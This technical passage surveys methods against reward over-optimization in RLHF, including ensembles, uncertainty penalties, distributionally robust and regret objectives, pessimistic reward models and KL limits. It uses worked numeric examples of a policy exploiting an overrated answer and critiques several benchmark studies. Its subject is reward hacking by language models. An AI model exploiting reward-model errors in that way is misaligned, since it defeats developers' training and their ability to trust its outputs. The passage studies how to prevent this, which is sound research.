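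An uncertain reward can also be used consistently without pessimism. Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-penalized training as Bayesian updating. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging over the uncertainty under this interpretation gives an effective reward of β log E_p[exp(r/β)]. Uncertainty raises this reward because the formula uses the ordinary average of the multipliers exp(r/β). They recommend the pessimistic version because the aim is to prevent reward hacking.

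### Rules for combining several reward models

p usually comes from an ensemble of reward models that score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from the robust formula.

When β is large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 for every score, and expanding the logarithm gives

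r̃ ≈ mean − variance/(2β)

As β grows further, the variance term vanishes and r̃ approaches the mean. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the expression is exact at every β, so the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) gives the robust reward. As β shrinks to zero, the lowest score dominates the average of exp(−r/β), and r̃ approaches that score.

Suppose five reward models score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. The variance is 5 if we divide the sum of squared deviations by four, as Hahami and colleagues do.

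| Rule | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robust formula | −1.20 | −0.42 | 1.52 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | −3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The variance rule is a good approximation at β = 5, but at β = 0.5 it falls below the lowest of the five scores, which no reweighting of them could do. It is close at β = 1 partly by luck. Coste and colleagues compute the variance by dividing by the number of models instead, which gives a variance of 4 and a result of 0.

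Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance of five scores has a relative error of about 71%. Their choice of λ also sets the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to the policy's KL coefficient, though they note that the two can differ. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in some PPO runs, while their KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty.

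All these rules assume that the models' scores share a scale. The Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so the fifth model's −2 might mean that it scores every answer to this prompt 5 points lower than the others do. The minimum would then be that model's score for every answer to the prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls each model's scores towards a common zero.

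Suppose all five models score the answer at 3 when its true reward is −5. The mean and the minimum are 3, the variance is 0, and the robust formula gives 3 at every β. At β = 1, training multiplies the answer's probability by 20 when it should divide it by 148. The KL adversary can only reweight scores that some model gave. This is the same support problem that f-divergence sets have. A normal distribution around 3 would include −5, but we would have to choose its standard deviation. Lowering the score of the exploit in the running example by 8 points at β = 1 would take a standard deviation of 4.

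### Whether ensemble members disagree where they are wrong

The value of an ensemble therefore depends on whether its members disagree about the answers that training makes common. Coste and colleagues tested this using the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons, which differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

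With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither the minimum nor the variance rule led to over-optimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2.

During PPO against the mean, the variance between members grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5 times with noisy ones. The policy was evidently moving towards answers the members disagreed on. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%, partly because the penalty discourages answers with high variance whether or not their scores are wrong. The gold scores are better evidence that the penalty helped. Coste and colleagues didn't report whether the answers with the highest variance were the ones the proxies overrated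 most.

The design also favours ensembles because the gold model's labels, with or without random flips, contain few of the consistent human habits that could mislead every member in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human judgements instead. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, with up to 3 billion parameters. On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points.

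The reward models disagreed on new outputs. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. As reinforcement learning went on, the models' rankings of the policy's answers agreed less and less, especially under a weak KL penalty. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, and they overrated answers that one of them had selected. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs therefore produced better policies and less frequent over-optimization than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning.

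Disagreement grew with the induced shift in these experiments, but it did not reveal the most visible failures. In dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, or against three of its five members individually, roughly half were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Every member rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

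Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by arguing that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between better and worse answers, but can all extrapolate in the same direction far from the data. They used two automatic judges, a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data and a general language model that had not seen it. The general model's ratings showed more cases in which further training made the policy worse, which supports their explanation.

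*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute an ensemble needs by sharing one network among several reward models and giving each its own last layer. It takes the minimum of their scores and reports that this handles uncertainty better than the mean or a penalized mean, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues generally found the minimum inferior. Models that share everything except the last layer have less room to make different mistakes than models pretrained separately.

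Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation*, use a family of reward models without reinforcement learning. They address a flaw in DPO, which gives each answer an implicit reward of β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. DPO's loss on a comparison keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards grows, so the rewards can drift towards infinity, and sometimes even the preferred answers lose all their probability. Fisch and colleagues instead train the policy to match the scores of an explicit reward model, which gives the implicit reward a finite target. If the reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, the log ratios should differ by 2/β. To allow for errors in the reward model, they optimize against a family of models that is likely to include at least one reasonable proxy.

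In the experiments, this made the policy more robust to shifts in the preference annotations. Training a policy causes a different shift, so the result is only indirect evidence about errors on the policy's new outputs. The method also depends on the family containing a good proxy, which it doesn't if every member overrates the same exploit.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Scoring with an ensemble takes more memory and computation than scoring with a single reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid this with AdvPO, which needs one reward model and the hidden states of its training answers. Their matrix M is like the one for hidden-space distance, but they build it from the hidden states of single labelled answers instead of the differences within comparisons. The score is again w · h(y),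 and the adversary may choose any weights w′ that remain plausible given the data, meaning those with (w′ − w)ᵀM(w′ − w) ≤ b².

If g is the average hidden state of the policy's answers, the lowest average score over this set is

w · g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO measures g relative to a set of acceptable reference answers, so that pessimism doesn't push the policy away from answers already known to be good. The same w′ must be used for all answers, so the penalty is smaller than the average of penalties computed separately for each answer. For instance, if a policy alternates between two answers with opposite hidden states, no single change to the weights can lower both scores, so the penalty is zero. Ono and colleagues object that the correction follows one direction for all answers and doesn't separate reliable scores from unreliable ones.

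Zhang, Ton and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether uncertainty tracks error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by PPO with no KL penalty, to provoke over-optimization, and recorded its answers every ten steps. The table gives the correlation between each uncertainty measure and the gap between the proxy score and the score of a 13-billion-parameter gold model.

| Uncertainty measure | Dialogue | Summaries |
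|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of one 7-billion-parameter model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three models of 7 billion | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Three models of 3 billion | 0.79 | −0.59 |

On summaries, the small ensemble became more confident as its error grew, and using five small models instead of three didn't fix this. The other two measures rose with the error, which is encouraging, but correlations this close to 1 probably describe averages over many answers. Both the error and the uncertainty rise during training, so their averages would correlate even if the measure couldn't pick out the overrated answers within a batch. The theory behind the measure also assumes an infinitely wide network, and the researchers tuned b because they couldn't calculate it reliably.

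A measure based on hidden states can also miss an exploit that looks like an exaggerated good answer. Suppose the exploit's hidden state points the same way as a good answer's but is five times as long, which gives the scores of 10 and 2 in the running example. Every w′ then scores the exploit at five times the good answer, so pessimism shrinks both scores in proportion, which has the same effect on these two answers as raising β. If the exploit's hidden state instead points in a direction that no labelled answer covers, the penalty is much larger and can bring the exploit's score below the good answer's.

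### Uncertainty about the direction of an update

Ono and colleagues' training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each sampled answer's effect on the policy by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is again the smallest last-layer change that flips the sign of the answer's advantage. With ε = 0.2, an answer with Δ = 0.5 keeps 60% of its effect, while an answer with Δ = 0.1 gets a weight of −1, which reverses its effect. They set ε so that a chosen share of each batch, between 10% and 50%, gets a negative weight.

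Each answer has its own adversary because a single adversary acting on the sum of a group's scores could not lower it. The scores are measured relative to the group's average, so they add up to zero whatever the reward model's weights.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries and general instructions with policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and used larger models as the gold standard. In the runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 52.9% of pairs, averaged over ordinary training, which is barely better than chance. With the weighting, and 40% of answers below the threshold, the agreement was 62.8%. Both cases used the same kind of reward model, so the weighted policy evidently kept to answers that the reward model could score more accurately.

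That doesn't establish that Δ identifies the wrong scores. Ono and colleagues compared Δ with the gold model's judgement on answers from the reference policy, and found more agreement where Δ was larger. For later policies they checked only that a score with a large Δ was hard to change by perturbing the whole reward model, and such a score can still be wrong. The weights depended mostly on how far an answer's score was from the group's average. Weighting by that difference alone gave a win rate of 54%, against 60% for the full method and 21% for ordinary training, so much of the benefit may come from ignoring answers that the reward model scores near the group's average.

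The method can fail to single out an exploit, even though an exploit usually scores far from the average. In a group of seven ordinary answers and one exploit from the running example, the exploit scores 8.75 above the average and the others score 1.25 below it, so the exploit is seven times as far from the average. If the ordinary answers share one hidden state, the exploit is also seven times as far from the average hidden state. Δ is then the same for all eight answers, and the method gives them equal weights.

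The weighting didn't replace the KL penalty either. When Ono and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001 in the same summary task, the gold reward collapsed both with and without the weighting.

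## What worst-case training costs in performance

Training on a pessimistic score protects the policy from the reward model's errors, but it also discourages good outputs that the reward model scores correctly. Suppose the reward model scores an unusual proof at 5, and the plausible scores run from −1 to 6. A policy that trains on −1 will avoid the proof even if it is correct. A wider ambiguity set covers larger errors, but it also lets the adversary lower more of the scores that the reward model got right.

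### Sets so wide that the data stop mattering

Portfolio theory shows where a growing set leads. For a decision x with uncertain cost w per unit, *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) gives the worst case over a Wasserstein set of radius r around P₀ as

E_P₀[w · x] + r · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is a measure of the decision's size. The data enter only through the first term, and r multiplies only the second, so the best decision shrinks towards zero as r grows. Carassus and Wiesel (2023), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*, prove a similar limit for an investor. If the investor has to hold some risky assets, the limit is an equal split among them. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also arrive at equal weights, whatever the assets' past returns were. If returns can't leave a known range, the data stop mattering at a finite radius. *Certified High-Dimensional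 Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) shows that beyond this radius the best portfolio holds only the assets whose worst possible return is highest.

A policy is like a portfolio that spreads probability over answers instead of money over assets. If worst-case training considers a very wide set of rewards, a policy trained with a KL penalty stays at the reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy moves towards giving every possible answer equal probability, and most possible answers are random strings of tokens.

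### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

DRO reduces performance well before that limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) gives the example of a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand is roughly normal, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the Wasserstein radius is also 10. The newsvendor orders 116.60 papers under ordinary optimization, because an unsold paper costs little, and 111.54 under DRO. The smaller order raises the lowest expected profit among distributions within that radius by 0.21 and reduces the highest by 1.54.

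Distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO) gives the adversary a different target. For each distribution in the set, it compares the chosen decision with the best decision for that same distribution, and it minimizes the largest gap:

min over x, max over P in 𝒫, of { E_P[ℓ(x, ξ)] − min over x′ of E_P[ℓ(x′, ξ)] }

*Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026), a paper on where to place capacity, says that DRO aims to "protect the bill" and that minimizing regret aims to "protect the decision". A recession that hurts every decision equally raises the worst-case loss but not the regret.

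| Newsvendor's method | Papers ordered | Lowest expected profit | Highest expected profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimization | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| DRRO | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

DRRO can order more newspapers as the radius grows, and some researchers object to a robust method that becomes less conservative under greater uncertainty. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the direction should depend on the costs of ordering too many and too few. If newspapers are expensive, DRRO orders fewer as the radius grows. When the radius is small and the loss is smooth with a single best decision, DRRO's decision is almost the same as that of ordinary optimization, whereas DRO's typically moves away from it in proportion to the radius.

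Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, analyze how much performance DRO loses for linear models that predict m outputs from p inputs, when the distribution in use may differ from the training distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε. Ordinary fitting can have unlimited regret. DRO's regret is finite but can exceed the best achievable by a factor of roughly √min(p, m) + √(m/κ), where κ measures how sensitive the problem is to small shifts. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and κ = 4, that factor is about 15, up to a constant. DRRO achieves the best rate, and so does ordinary fitting with a simple penalty on the size of the coefficients. DRO also achieves it when there are only a few outputs or ε is small enough. These results assume that the shift doesn't depend on the fitted model.

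### Regret over reward functions

Wang and colleagues applied the regret objective to RLHF. Their ambiguity set contains distributions over reward functions, but a policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward function. For a single prompt, the set therefore reduces to all lists of scores whose absolute differences from the proxy's scores sum to at most a budget δ.

Under DRO, the adversary does the most damage by subtracting the whole budget from the score of the policy's most probable answer. DRO therefore maximizes

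E_π[r̂] − δ · (the largest probability that π gives to any answer)

The penalty is the same whichever answer has that probability, so it ignores the proxy's ranking.

Under DRRO, the policy competes with a rival that knows the true scores and always gives the best answer y. The adversary adds the whole budget to the score of y. This gives the rival δ and the policy only δ · π(y), so the largest regret is

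max over y of { r̂(y) − E_π[r̂] + δ · (1 − π(y)) }

Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that computing the worst-case regret is NP-hard even for some simple losses. The computation is easier here because the policy can assign any probabilities to the answers to a prompt, and the worst case can be found by checking one answer at a time.

Suppose three answers have proxy scores 3, 2 and 1, and the budget δ is 4. If DRO spreads the policy evenly over the top one, two or three answers, its objective is 3 − 4 = −1, 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 or 2 − 1.33 = 0.67. The last is the highest, so DRO gives each answer a probability of one third. DRRO raises each answer's probability until r̂(y) − δ · π(y) falls to a common level, here 2/3, which gives probabilities of 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083. All the true rewards in the next table are inside the uncertainty set.

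| True rewards of the three answers | Always the top-scored answer | DRRO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 (proxy correct) | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 7, 2, 1 (top answer underrated) | 7.00 | 4.83 | 3.33 |
| 1, 2, 3 (ranking reversed) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| −1, 2, 1 (top answer overrated) | −1.00 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The largest possible regret is 2.17 for DRRO, 3 for always giving the top-scored answer and 3.67 for DRO, so on this measure DRO does worse than no protection. DRO spreads its probability evenly at any budget above 3, while DRRO keeps using the proxy's ranking but relies on it less as the budget grows. At a budget of 100, DRRO's probabilities are 0.343, 0.333 and 0.323, and it earns 2.02 if the proxy is correct.

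Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO earns at least as much true reward as DRO at the same budget whenever the proxy ranks all the answers correctly, even if its scores are badly distorted. The last two rows of the table show that the theorem needs this condition, since DRO earns more when the top-scored answer is overrated.

### The bonus for under-used answers

No one can list every answer to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues built the idea into group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt (16 in their experiments), scores them, subtracts the group's average, and divides by its standard deviation. DRRO adds a bonus to each score before this normalization. The bonus is largest for answers with a high proxy score and a low probability under the current policy, relative to the rest of the group. A temperature τ controls how many answers share the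 bonus.

The budget grows as the policy moves. In the theory, it is a base amount plus α times the measured KL divergence from the reference policy, and in the reported runs it is α times the KL, smoothed over the last 20 updates. The justification is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which includes an exponential average of the error. Wang and colleagues treat this average as a constant and choose α by tuning. Rare answers dominate the average, so an α that suits one reward model may not suit another.

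The bonus doesn't penalize exploits and may help them. Suppose a group contains one exploit with a score of 10, five good answers with a score of 2 and ten ordinary ones with a score of 0, all about equally probable as individual texts. Under GRPO, the good answers score 0.31 standard deviations above the group's average, so training makes them more likely. With a budget of 40 and τ = 2, settings that Wang and colleagues tested, the bonus gives the exploit 34.5 of the 40 points. The good answers then score 0.11 standard deviations below average, so training makes them less likely. The bonus moves away from a text that becomes very probable, which helps stop the policy from repeating one answer but gives little protection against an exploit that the policy can word in thousands of ways.

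### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested DRRO with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on prompts from HH-RLHF. Their proxy reward model had about 184 million parameters, and they fine-tuned it on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold reward model. After this training, the two reward models agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, measured as the improvement over the starting policy.

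| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
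| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

BSPO gives a very low value to tokens that a separate model considers unlikely under the training data. InfoRM subtracts a penalty computed from a compressed representation of the answer. Both peaked below plain PPO, as did the two ensembles. DRO reached about the same KL as the best version of DRRO but little more than half the gold reward. This is consistent with the theory, in which DRO does not preserve the proxy's ranking.

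The ensemble results are less informative about pessimism. The ensemble had five small reward models with different architectures. Its plain mean, which isn't pessimistic, peaked at 0.94, and subtracting the variance raised the peak to 1.00. The ensemble's weakness probably came from its models or their calibration. The runs also had no KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues had needed a small one to prevent over-optimization with their pessimistic ensembles under PPO.

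That omission also limits the comparison between DRRO and PPO. Developers commonly run PPO with a KL penalty, and the benchmark doesn't show whether DRRO beats that version. Wang and colleagues argue that a penalty only restricts how far the policy can follow a wrong score, whereas their method changes the score.

Tuning may also have favoured DRRO. Wang and colleagues searched over budgets, values of α and temperatures, judging the results with a stronger reward model, and they describe no comparable search for the other methods. They selected α = 10, the largest value in their grid. The DRO runs used a fixed budget, while the best DRRO runs used a growing one. The version of DRRO that gives the whole bonus to one answer peaked slightly below PPO, so DRRO's advantage depends on how it is implemented.

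The gold model that judges the methods is a reward model fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, so it may make the same errors as the proxy. It also determines where each method's peak lies, and developers without a gold model couldn't know to stop training there. DRRO's advantage depended on the proxy's quality. The methods' curves lay close together with a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, and further apart with the original small proxy, which agreed on 73.6% before fine-tuning.

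### A claim that caution increases reward hacking

Sahoo and colleagues report a different cost. Their three DPO policies used β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a larger β is more conservative. In the second stage, when each policy trained against the reward ensemble, they measured reward hacking by comparing the proxy reward at step t with the accuracy on GSM8K at that step:

gap(t) = proxy(t)/(|proxy(0)| + ε) − accuracy(t)/(accuracy(0) + ε)

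where ε is about 0.0000001. Adding up the gap over the steps at which it was positive gave 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the policy with the most conservative first stage had the highest total.

The measure is fragile. The gap was negative for most of training, which means that accuracy had improved more than the proxy, relative to where each started. The paper instead interprets a negative gap as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance. In the run with the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million. An initial accuracy of zero would explain this, because dividing a later accuracy of 36% by ε gives about 3 million. Any step with a correct answer would then have a very large negative gap and add nothing to the total. The least conservative policy may therefore have had the lowest total because of one bad first measurement. The proxy half of the formula has a related problem, since the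 zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a larger β lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, and that the narrower policy then exploits the reward models faster. But the three entropies were all about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative policy gained entropy during the second stage. They state in the main text that entropy falls as β grows, but conclude in an appendix proof that it rises. Neither is true in general. In the running example, entropy falls from 0.98 nats at β = 1 to 0.60 at β = 2 because the reference policy mostly gives ordinary answers. If it gave all answers equally often, entropy would rise with β.

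Sahoo and colleagues also used a stronger second-stage KL penalty for larger β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. They report a statistically significant ordering, but three runs are too few to establish statistical significance.

The formula for π* predicts the opposite result if both stages use the same proxy, because the two tilts multiply. In the running example, two stages at β = 2 are equivalent to a single stage at β = 1, with a true reward of −2.48. A more conservative first stage, at β = 4, raises the true reward after the second stage to about zero.

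### Where pessimism has paid

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, offer better evidence on what pessimism can do. Their method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model before policy training begins. It looks for the reward function r that minimizes

E_{π_r}[r] − E_{π₀}[r] + λ · (comparison loss of r)

where π_r returns the answer that r scores highest among 64 samples, and λ sets the weight of the human comparisons. Training lowers the scores of the answers that best-of-64 selects, except where the comparisons support those scores. This can correct an exploit that nobody has labelled, provided the sampling finds it. In the running example, about one set of 64 samples in 157 contains the exploit.

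They tested PET on the summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues, using policies and reward models with 1 billion parameters. The table gives the share of summaries that a 32-billion-parameter language model preferred to human-written ones.

| PPO trained on | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% at 9.2 nats | 7.2% at 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% at 11.6 nats | 40.8% at 114.0 nats |

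Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, but training against the pessimistic one didn't. The pessimistic policy moved 12 times as far from the starting policy as the KL-penalized ordinary one, but its win rate was only 0.6 points higher. Pessimism and the KL penalty worked about equally well separately, and combining them lowered the win rate. On film reviews, where the labelling model also measured success, PET, the pessimistic method, reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for DPO. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it compares PET only with best-of-n policies covered by the comparison data.

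Coverage largely determines whether pessimism helps. A pessimistic method needs good data only about the best policy. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show that without pessimism, guaranteeing a good choice may take data about every policy. But Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove that this advantage isn't universal. They studied rules that choose the option with the highest value of

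average rating + α/√(number of ratings)

A rule is pessimistic if α is negative and optimistic if α is positive. If α is suitably bounded, every such rule achieves nearly the best possible worst-case regret. But any rule that is optimal on some problems has regret on others that is arbitrarily worse than the best achievable there.

Pessimism does well if the data cover at least one good option, but not if they cover only bad ones. Suppose nine answers have a true reward of 0 and 100 ratings each, while a tenth has a true reward of 1 and a single rating. Each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest average picks the tenth answer about 80% of the time. A pessimistic rule that first subtracts two standard errors from each average picks it about 17% of the time.

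Xiao and colleagues still find that pessimism is the better choice when there are many options and which ones have plenty of data is random. With ten options, five of them well covered, the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic one at least 99.6% of the time. Pessimism also works better when the reference policy already writes decent answers, because its samples include good ones. It loses more performance when the reference policy almost never writes the best kind of answer, such as a proof by an unfamiliar method.

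### Cheap errors and catastrophic ones

When the top-scored answer may be an exploit, the choice between worst-case value and worst-case regret depends on how bad that answer could be. In the running example, suppose the developers know that the exploit's true reward is either 10, as the proxy predicts, or much lower. Good answers are worth 2 either way, and training has no KL penalty. A policy trained for worst-case value always gives good answers if the lower reward is below 2, while one trained for worst-case regret gives the exploit with the probability that makes its regret the same in both cases.

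| Exploit's reward if the proxy is wrong | Exploit's probability under DRRO | DRRO's reward if the proxy is right | DRRO's reward if the proxy is wrong | DRO's reward in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 9.11 | 1.11 | 2 |
| −5 | 53% | 6.27 | −1.73 | 2 |
| −1,000 | 0.8% | 2.06 | −5.94 | 2 |

In the first row, the error does little harm, and DRRO risks losing less than 1 point for a possible gain of about 7. DRO's caution is hard to justify here, as it is when the newsvendor's papers are cheap. At −5, DRRO gives the exploit more than half the time, because it counts a missed reward of 10 as a loss of 8 points. If the exploit is a fabricated medical answer, few developers would accept that trade-off. At −1,000, DRRO is very cautious but still gives the catastrophic answer about once in 126 times, while DRO never gives it.

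## Limiting how far the policy may move

DRO and regret optimization both require an estimate of how bad an answer could be if the proxy is wrong about it. Limiting the policy's movement does not, because developers can compute that movement from the probabilities that two policies give to the same text. They can limit each update, the total distance from the reference policy, or both. Limits on single updates keep training stable, but only a limit on the total distance restrains an induced shift.

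### Limits on a single update

In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford asked how far a reinforcement learning algorithm can safely move in one update, using only data from situations the old policy visited. Their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes the two policies, following the proposed one with probability α and the old one otherwise. The predicted gain is proportional to α, but the prediction error is proportional to α² because it arises only when the mixture departs from the old policy twice, first to reach a different situation and then again once there. So if the predicted gain is positive, a small enough α guarantees a real improvement.

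John Schulman and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks in 2015 with trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Let J be a policy's average total reward, and let L be the estimate of J from the old policy's data. Then

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · KL(π_old ‖ π_new), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

The KL divergence here is the maximum over all situations, and ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any action has over the old policy's average. The discount factor γ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is about 39,600, so the bound permits only very small steps. In practice, TRPO drops the penalty and caps the average KL of each update at a fixed value such as 0.01 nats.

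PPO, which followed in 2017, uses a simpler rule. For each sampled action it takes the importance weight w of the new policy relative to the old one, and the action's advantage A, and maximizes the average of

min( w · A, clip(w) · A )

where clip(w) usually holds w between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, making it more probable still adds nothing to the objective in that update. The next update starts from the new policy, with w back at 1. If each answer in the running example counts as one action, 48 such updates are enough to raise the exploit's share from 0.0001 to 57%, its share at β = 1.

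The J in these bounds is the average of the reward the algorithm receives, which in RLHF is the proxy r̂. When a whole answer counts as one decision, γ is 0, so the error term vanishes and the bound becomes exact, but it still applies only to the proxy reward. In the running example, every small step from β = 2 to β = 1 raises the proxy reward while the true reward collapses, and a perfect trust-region method would accept each step.

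### How small steps add up

Step limits also give little information about the total distance. Suppose again that the proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s under the reference policy, and that each update raises the mean by a fixed amount without changing the spread. KL then grows with the square of the total shift in the mean.

| Rise in mean score per step | KL per step (nats) | Steps to a rise of 10s | Sum of the step costs | KL from the reference |
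|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1s | 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.01s | 0.00005 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |

Developers who tighten the step limit and train for longer reach the same policy, but the KL divergences of the individual steps add up to a smaller total. This fits the roughly quadratic growth of KL in the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues. In the running example, the policy at β = 2 is 0.12 nats from the reference, and the policy at β = 1 is 1.88 nats from the one at β = 2. These steps add up to 2.00 nats, but the policy at β = 1 is 4.77 nats from the reference.

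A total limit therefore has to measure distance from a fixed reference policy, unless the developers deliberately move the reference after retraining the reward model. The usual KL penalty does this, but its strength is hard to set. Lowering β from 1.5 to 1 in the running example raises the distance from 0.45 to 4.77 nats and the exploit's share from 6% to 57%. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, had the same problem with a real language model. Once their policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed a fixed penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. They replaced the penalty with a hard limit, building the policy network so that its KL divergence from the reference could not exceed a number they supplied.

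### What each measure charges for a rare answer

A total limit could use any measure of distance. Besides KL and chi-squared, another candidate is Rényi divergence, which for an order a > 1 is

D_a(π ‖ π₀) = log( Σ π₀(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y)]^a ) / (a − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches the KL divergence as a falls to 1, equals log(1 + chi-squared) at a = 2, and approaches the log of the largest probability ratio as a grows to infinity.

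| Distance from the reference policy | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.12 | 4.77 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.00 | 8.10 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 4.83 | 8.65 |
| Chi-squared | 1.73 | 3,288 |

From β = 2 to β = 1, KL rises about 40-fold and chi-squared about 1,900-fold. Chi-squared also has a direct connection to the reward model's error. If e(y) is the amount by which the proxy overrates answer y, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

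E_π[e] ≤ √( (1 + chi-squared) · E_π₀[e²] )

At β = 1 the right-hand side is 57.3 × 0.15 = 8.6, which equals the average overrating. This guarantee requires only the average squared error under the reference policy, whereas the KL version required an exponential average of the error. But if the labelled sample contains no exploit, the estimate of the average squared error is also zero.

Suppose the developers maximize the average proxy reward within a chi-squared limit. Setting the derivative to zero makes each answer's probability ratio linear in its score, instead of exponential as under KL:

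π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, r̂(y) − t) / c

with t and c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one and the policy stays within the limit. The next table gives the resulting policies.

| Chi-squared limit | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.97 |
| 9.16 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| 3,288 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −2.01 |

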